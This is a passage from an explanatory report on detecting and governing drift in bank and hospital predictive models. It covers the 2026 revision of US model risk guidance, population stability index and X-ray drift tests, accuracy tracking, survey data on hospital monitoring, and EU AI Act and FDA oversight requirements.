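Evidence that effective challenge works is harder to find, because a bank that fixes a model in time has no loss to explain. The agencies suggested judging validators' influence by how often a bank had changed a model or its use because of the validators' work. Those figures from many banks, together with data on how the models later performed, would be more informative than one scandal.

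### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC published with its Bulletin 2026-13. The table compares the old and new guidance for banks.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
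| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence and standing |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model and its use |
| Ongoing monitoring | Detailed advice | Kept, with less detail |
| Outcomes analysis | Detailed advice, including early-warning measures | Kept, with less detail |
| Overrides | Record them and track their results | No mention |
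| Criticism from users | Valuable, but often weak and one-sided | Valuable |
| Authority to restrict a model | Risk-control staff should have it | Critics need enough standing to make changes |

The new guidance keeps effective challenge almost unchanged but no longer covers how pay can encourage it. It still clearly advises banks to look for distribution shift by monitoring changes in customers, markets and the relevance of data. If a model deteriorates, banks can adjust it, rebuild it or apply an overlay.

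The omissions affect the part of the process that depends on individual judgment. Tracking overrides lets a bank learn from its loan officers' corrections, and the warning about one-sided criticism explains why it should not rely on their complaints. Banks can still track overrides and heed the warning, and many probably will, since they have spent 15 years building these systems.

Banks are now under less pressure to question their models. The 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. According to a footnote, the agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks whose models are unusually complex or widely used may also need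 it.

The agencies defend the change as a way to fit the work to each bank's size, complexity and risks, and the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026) repeats this argument. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more principles-based. The change could help banks catch shifts, because validators who no longer have to review every minor model each year can spend more time on the important ones.

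The software vendor MathWorks takes a more critical view, arguing that the risk has moved to the decision about how much each model matters. A bank that wrongly classes a model as minor may hardly check it. Distribution shift makes this mistake more likely, because a model's importance can change with conditions. A model that predicts how many borrowers will ask to postpone payments might have seemed trivial in 2019 and become essential in April 2020. SR 26-2 partly addresses this by suggesting that banks watch for conditions that would make a minor model important.

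The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other machine learning models, such as those that predict loan defaults. Each bank has to decide what checks are appropriate for a language model that summarises loan applications. Such models may need more checking for shift, because banks often know little about how vendors train and change them. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC says regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these systems.

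Several other countries have issued guidance similar to SR 11-7, according to MathWorks' *SR 11-7*. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The regulator asks these banks to make a senior manager responsible for model risk, and to document and review overlays, which it calls post-model adjustments. Canada's bank regulator has revised its guideline E-23, effective May 2027, to cover insurers as well as banks and to include AI explicitly.

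## What can statistical monitoring catch, and what does it leave to people?

Bank regulators advise banks to question their models and also monitor them statistically, and hospitals can do the same. Monitoring software compares a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy with those of an earlier period. It can take over much of the work of noticing drift because it counts thousands of cases.

### Tests on inputs and outputs

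An input test starts with a reference period in which the model worked well, such as its first year in use. An analyst divides patients or borrowers into groups, such as ten age bands, and records the share of cases in each. Software then calculates the same shares for the latest month and measures how much they have changed. An output test does this with the model's scores or alerts. Both tests can run immediately because they don't need outcomes, but neither can detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs, and therefore the scores and alerts, stay the same.

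The population stability index (PSI) works for either test. Let *e* be the expected share of cases in a group, taken from the reference period, and *a* the actual share now. The index adds up one term for each group:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Any change in a group's share raises the total, because the two numbers multiplied for that group are both positive if its share has grown and both negative if it has shrunk. The table applies the formula to the sepsis alerts of spring 2020, when the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

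| Group | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.847 | 0.102 |
| No alert | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.12 | −0.141 | 0.017 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.119 |

Under the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes this rule to Lewis. The surge in sepsis alerts would count as small, although Michigan's nurses found it untenable. With the unrounded patient counts, the PSI is 0.10, on the border between no substantial change and a small one.

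These thresholds are conventions that ignore the number of cases. The same review cites Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods, approximately follows a chi-square distribution if nothing has changed. Suppose a hospital compares two months using ten groups. With 100 patients in each month, PSI would average about 0.18 by chance alone and would exceed 0.25 almost one time in five. With 10,000 patients in each month, PSI would exceed 0.0034 by chance only 5% of the time. A real change could then produce a PSI almost 30 times that high and still count as "no substantial change".

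Yurdakul and Naranjo recommend using the chi-square distribution to set the threshold. This shows whether a change is larger than chance would produce, but with 10,000 patients even a trivial change will exceed the threshold. The index also becomes infinite when a group appears in only one of the two periods. The first patient with a new diagnosis code would have the same effect as a thousand, unless an analyst merged the code with another group.

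### A chest X-ray model in the first wave

Images need a different kind of test because they have no age bands to count. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) monitored a model that screens for 14 findings, including pneumonia. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada.

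For the input test, a neural network reduced each X-ray to 512 numbers. The output test used the model's 14 predictions for each image, and a third test combined the two. Each test measured how much a recent set of X-rays differed from an older set, then shuffled the images between the sets many times to see how often chance produced a difference as large. To simulate monitoring during the pandemic, the researchers repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from about two months earlier.

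The model's average AUROC hardly changed during the first Covid-19 wave. The combined test flagged both the arrival of Covid-19 and the end of the wave, but with a delay that Kore and colleagues do not quantify. Part of the delay came from the method, which needed 500 recent images and so took longer when few patients came. During the wave, X-rays often showed a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage, and fewer patients came with other illnesses. Kore and colleagues describe both changes as obvious to human radiologists, who would presumably have noticed them before the software did.

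A hospital that tracked only AUROC would therefore have missed a major shift. The combined test detects differences in the data but does not measure whether they do harm, so a hospital that switched the model off at the first alarm would have lost a model that still ranked patients about as well as before.

The stable AUROC does not prove that the model was safe, either. It was an average over 14 findings, none of them Covid-19, and an average can hide a decline in one finding. When the researchers artificially changed which of two hospital sites the X-rays came from, the average accuracy measures changed by less than 3%, but the figures for individual findings changed more. Tracking each finding separately would catch more changes, but Kore and colleagues found those figures very noisy.

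The combined test was also much better at detecting some changes than others. The researchers replaced part of the recent set with patients from one group. With 4,000 images in each set, replacing 5% with patients aged 18 to 35 raised an alarm, but it took 30% for patients aged 65 or over. They could not explain the difference. With only 500 images in each set, the test did not raise an alarm even when they replaced half of the recent set with men. A small hospital would have to either test rarely, so that it could collect enough images, or miss all but the largest changes.

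Ginsberg and colleagues tried to build a test that responds only to harmful covariate shift. They train additional models to agree with the original on familiar cases but disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. If the new cases resemble the training data, the additional models can hardly disagree without also getting familiar cases wrong. If they can disagree easily, the training data do not determine the right predictions, so the original model's predictions are less trustworthy. The researchers report that their test outperformed earlier ones, particularly with as few as ten new cases.

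### Tracking accuracy once outcomes arrive

To track accuracy, software stores each prediction, waits for the outcome, and calculates a measure such as PPV or calibration for the latest batch of cases. The software raises an alarm if the result crosses a limit. Of the three kinds of monitoring, only accuracy tracking can reveal a pure concept shift.

At Northwell Health, Levy and colleagues checked their Covid-19 survival calculator on batches of 2,000 patients, moving forward 500 patients at a time. The system updated the calculator whenever the average gap between predicted and observed survival exceeded 3 percentage points. Northwell's 12 hospitals contributed an average of about 1,400 patients a month to the study, so 500 patients took about 11 days to arrive, and each patient's outcome took another 28 days. If survival suddenly changed, the first batch with 500 patients from after the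 change would still contain 1,500 from before it, so the change would appear at only about a quarter of its size.

Levy and colleagues say the system detected the loss of calibration immediately. But the first alarm is weak evidence that it works quickly, because the gap was already 4.7 points, above the 3-point limit, when they first tested the calculator.

Accuracy tracking can also fail when a hospital checks only a sample of its cases. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that reviews alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. If 8% of the alerts for men and 20% of those for women are false, the hospital measures a false alert rate of 9.2%, within its limit of 10%. If its patients later become 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the hospital still measures 9.2% if it keeps reviewing 90 men and 10 women. An input test would show that the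 sample no longer matches the patients.

### The price of fewer false alarms

A monitor that runs often enough will raise false alarms, and reducing them makes it slower to detect real drift. Suppose a hospital has 20 models that each send 60 alerts a week, and it wants to know if any model's PPV has fallen from 26% to 13%. By the formula used earlier for the nurse's alerts, 60 alerts are enough if the hospital accepts a false alarm in 5% of tests.

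| | False alarm in 5% of tests | False alarm in 0.1% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts needed for each test | About 60 | About 160 |
| Time to collect them | 7 days | 19 days |
| False alarms a year from 20 models | About 52 | Fewer than 1 |

In the second column, the constant 1.645 in the formula becomes 3.090. Waiting another 12 days seems reasonable, since a committee that investigated a false alarm every week could itself develop alert fatigue. But for a model that sends only 10 alerts a week, the wait would grow from six weeks to 16.

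People can shorten the wait if they know when something changed. If a laboratory announces that it will replace a blood test on 1 March, an analyst can plan a single comparison of alerts before and after that date. A 5% chance of a false alarm is acceptable for one comparison, so 60 alerts are enough.

### After the alarm

Someone then has to find the cause. Kore and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no trustworthy automated way to do so. For example, a monitor might show that twice as many patients as usual have no troponin result. The laboratory's computer may have stopped sending results, or doctors may have stopped ordering the test. A phone call to the laboratory could settle which it is. The hospital should repair the connection in the first case and perhaps retrain the model in the second. At the Mayo Clinic, it took interviews with staff to connect a surge in alerts to the end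 of universal masking.

People also have to judge whether the change does harm. Software can detect that a model now misses one more case of sepsis per 100 patients and sends seven more false alarms, but people have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one case. Software also cannot easily distinguish a failing model from one whose alerts lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event.

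Whether to pause or repair a model depends on what would replace it. Switching off a weak sepsis model may be safe on a ward where nurses check patients every hour and dangerous on one where they do not. Software can carry out a narrow repair by itself, as Northwell's did when it rescaled the calculator's predictions, but people had chosen the 3-point limit and the method of correction. A different shift might have needed a new model or none at all. Software can also warn users about unfamiliar cases, but users still have to decide what to do about each one.

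### How many hospitals check their models

Many US hospitals report testing their models locally. In a 2024 national survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 82% had tested the accuracy of at least some of their models on their own data, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. Fewer had covered all or most of their models, with 71% testing accuracy and 58% evaluating or monitoring after introduction.

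Only 41% of independent hospitals using predictive AI had tested the accuracy of most of their models, compared with 76% of hospitals in larger systems. For checks after the models were introduced, the figures were 38% and 62%. Independent hospitals also tend to have fewer patients, so any monitors they had would take longer to detect a shift.

The survey probably overstates how many hospitals could detect drift. It combined "evaluation or monitoring" in one question, so a hospital that checked a model once after installing it could give the same answer as one that checked every week. About half of the hospitals replied, and 18% of those using predictive AI did not know whether they had done such checks.

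Two thirds of the hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating it, and 74% named more than one accountable group. Sharing responsibility may bring in more expertise, but the survey did not cover who could switch a model off.

### What European law expects of overseers

The EU's AI Act calls for human overseers who can do all three jobs. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover AI in many medical devices, as well as models that assess people's creditworthiness. The current legal text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

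| Job | What overseers must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Noticing drift | Understand the system's limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance |
| Correcting a single output | Interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it |
| Pausing the model | Stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure |

The article does not require one person to do everything, so a hospital could assign analysts to watch for drift and nurses to correct outputs. A supplier whose product showed only individual scores would arguably not have made it possible to watch for drift.

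Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds this duty hard to enforce, and argues that the law focuses on suppliers and neglects causes such as the setting in which people use a system. Awareness may not be enough anyway, because the physicians in the Pakistani trial followed flawed advice despite 20 hours of training.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks and hospitals must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor their AI systems. If they have reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

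None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. They will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Even then, many older models will be exempt. The rules will cover a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 without following Article 14, as long as it did not significantly change the design. Models that nobody updates are especially exposed to drift, and the exemption could give some banks a reason not to rebuild them.

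The rules for medical devices may change again. The Commission had proposed exempting devices from most of the act's direct requirements, but Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to keep them covered, as Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports. Taylor Wessing expects the question to return in a separate revision of the EU's device rules (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, 2026).

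### Where the FDA stands

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor AI devices after sale, because performance can degrade in use, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. FDA guidance does not bind companies.

Later that year, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect changes in their inputs and outputs. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the agency stressed it was not setting proposed or final expectations. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that industry groups replied that existing quality rules, such as those on user feedback and complaints,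 would be enough. Using existing rules would avoid duplicate work, but complaints are a poor way to find drift because an individual wrong prediction may not look like a malfunction.

The FDA (2026) raised monitoring again in an August discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. In October, it listed AI among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

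The FDA is also starting to build its own surveillance system for AI devices. In December, it gave the contract to develop it to ECRI, the patient safety nonprofit that collects reports of AI errors, according to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices, but regulators have had no central way to track how they perform after sale.
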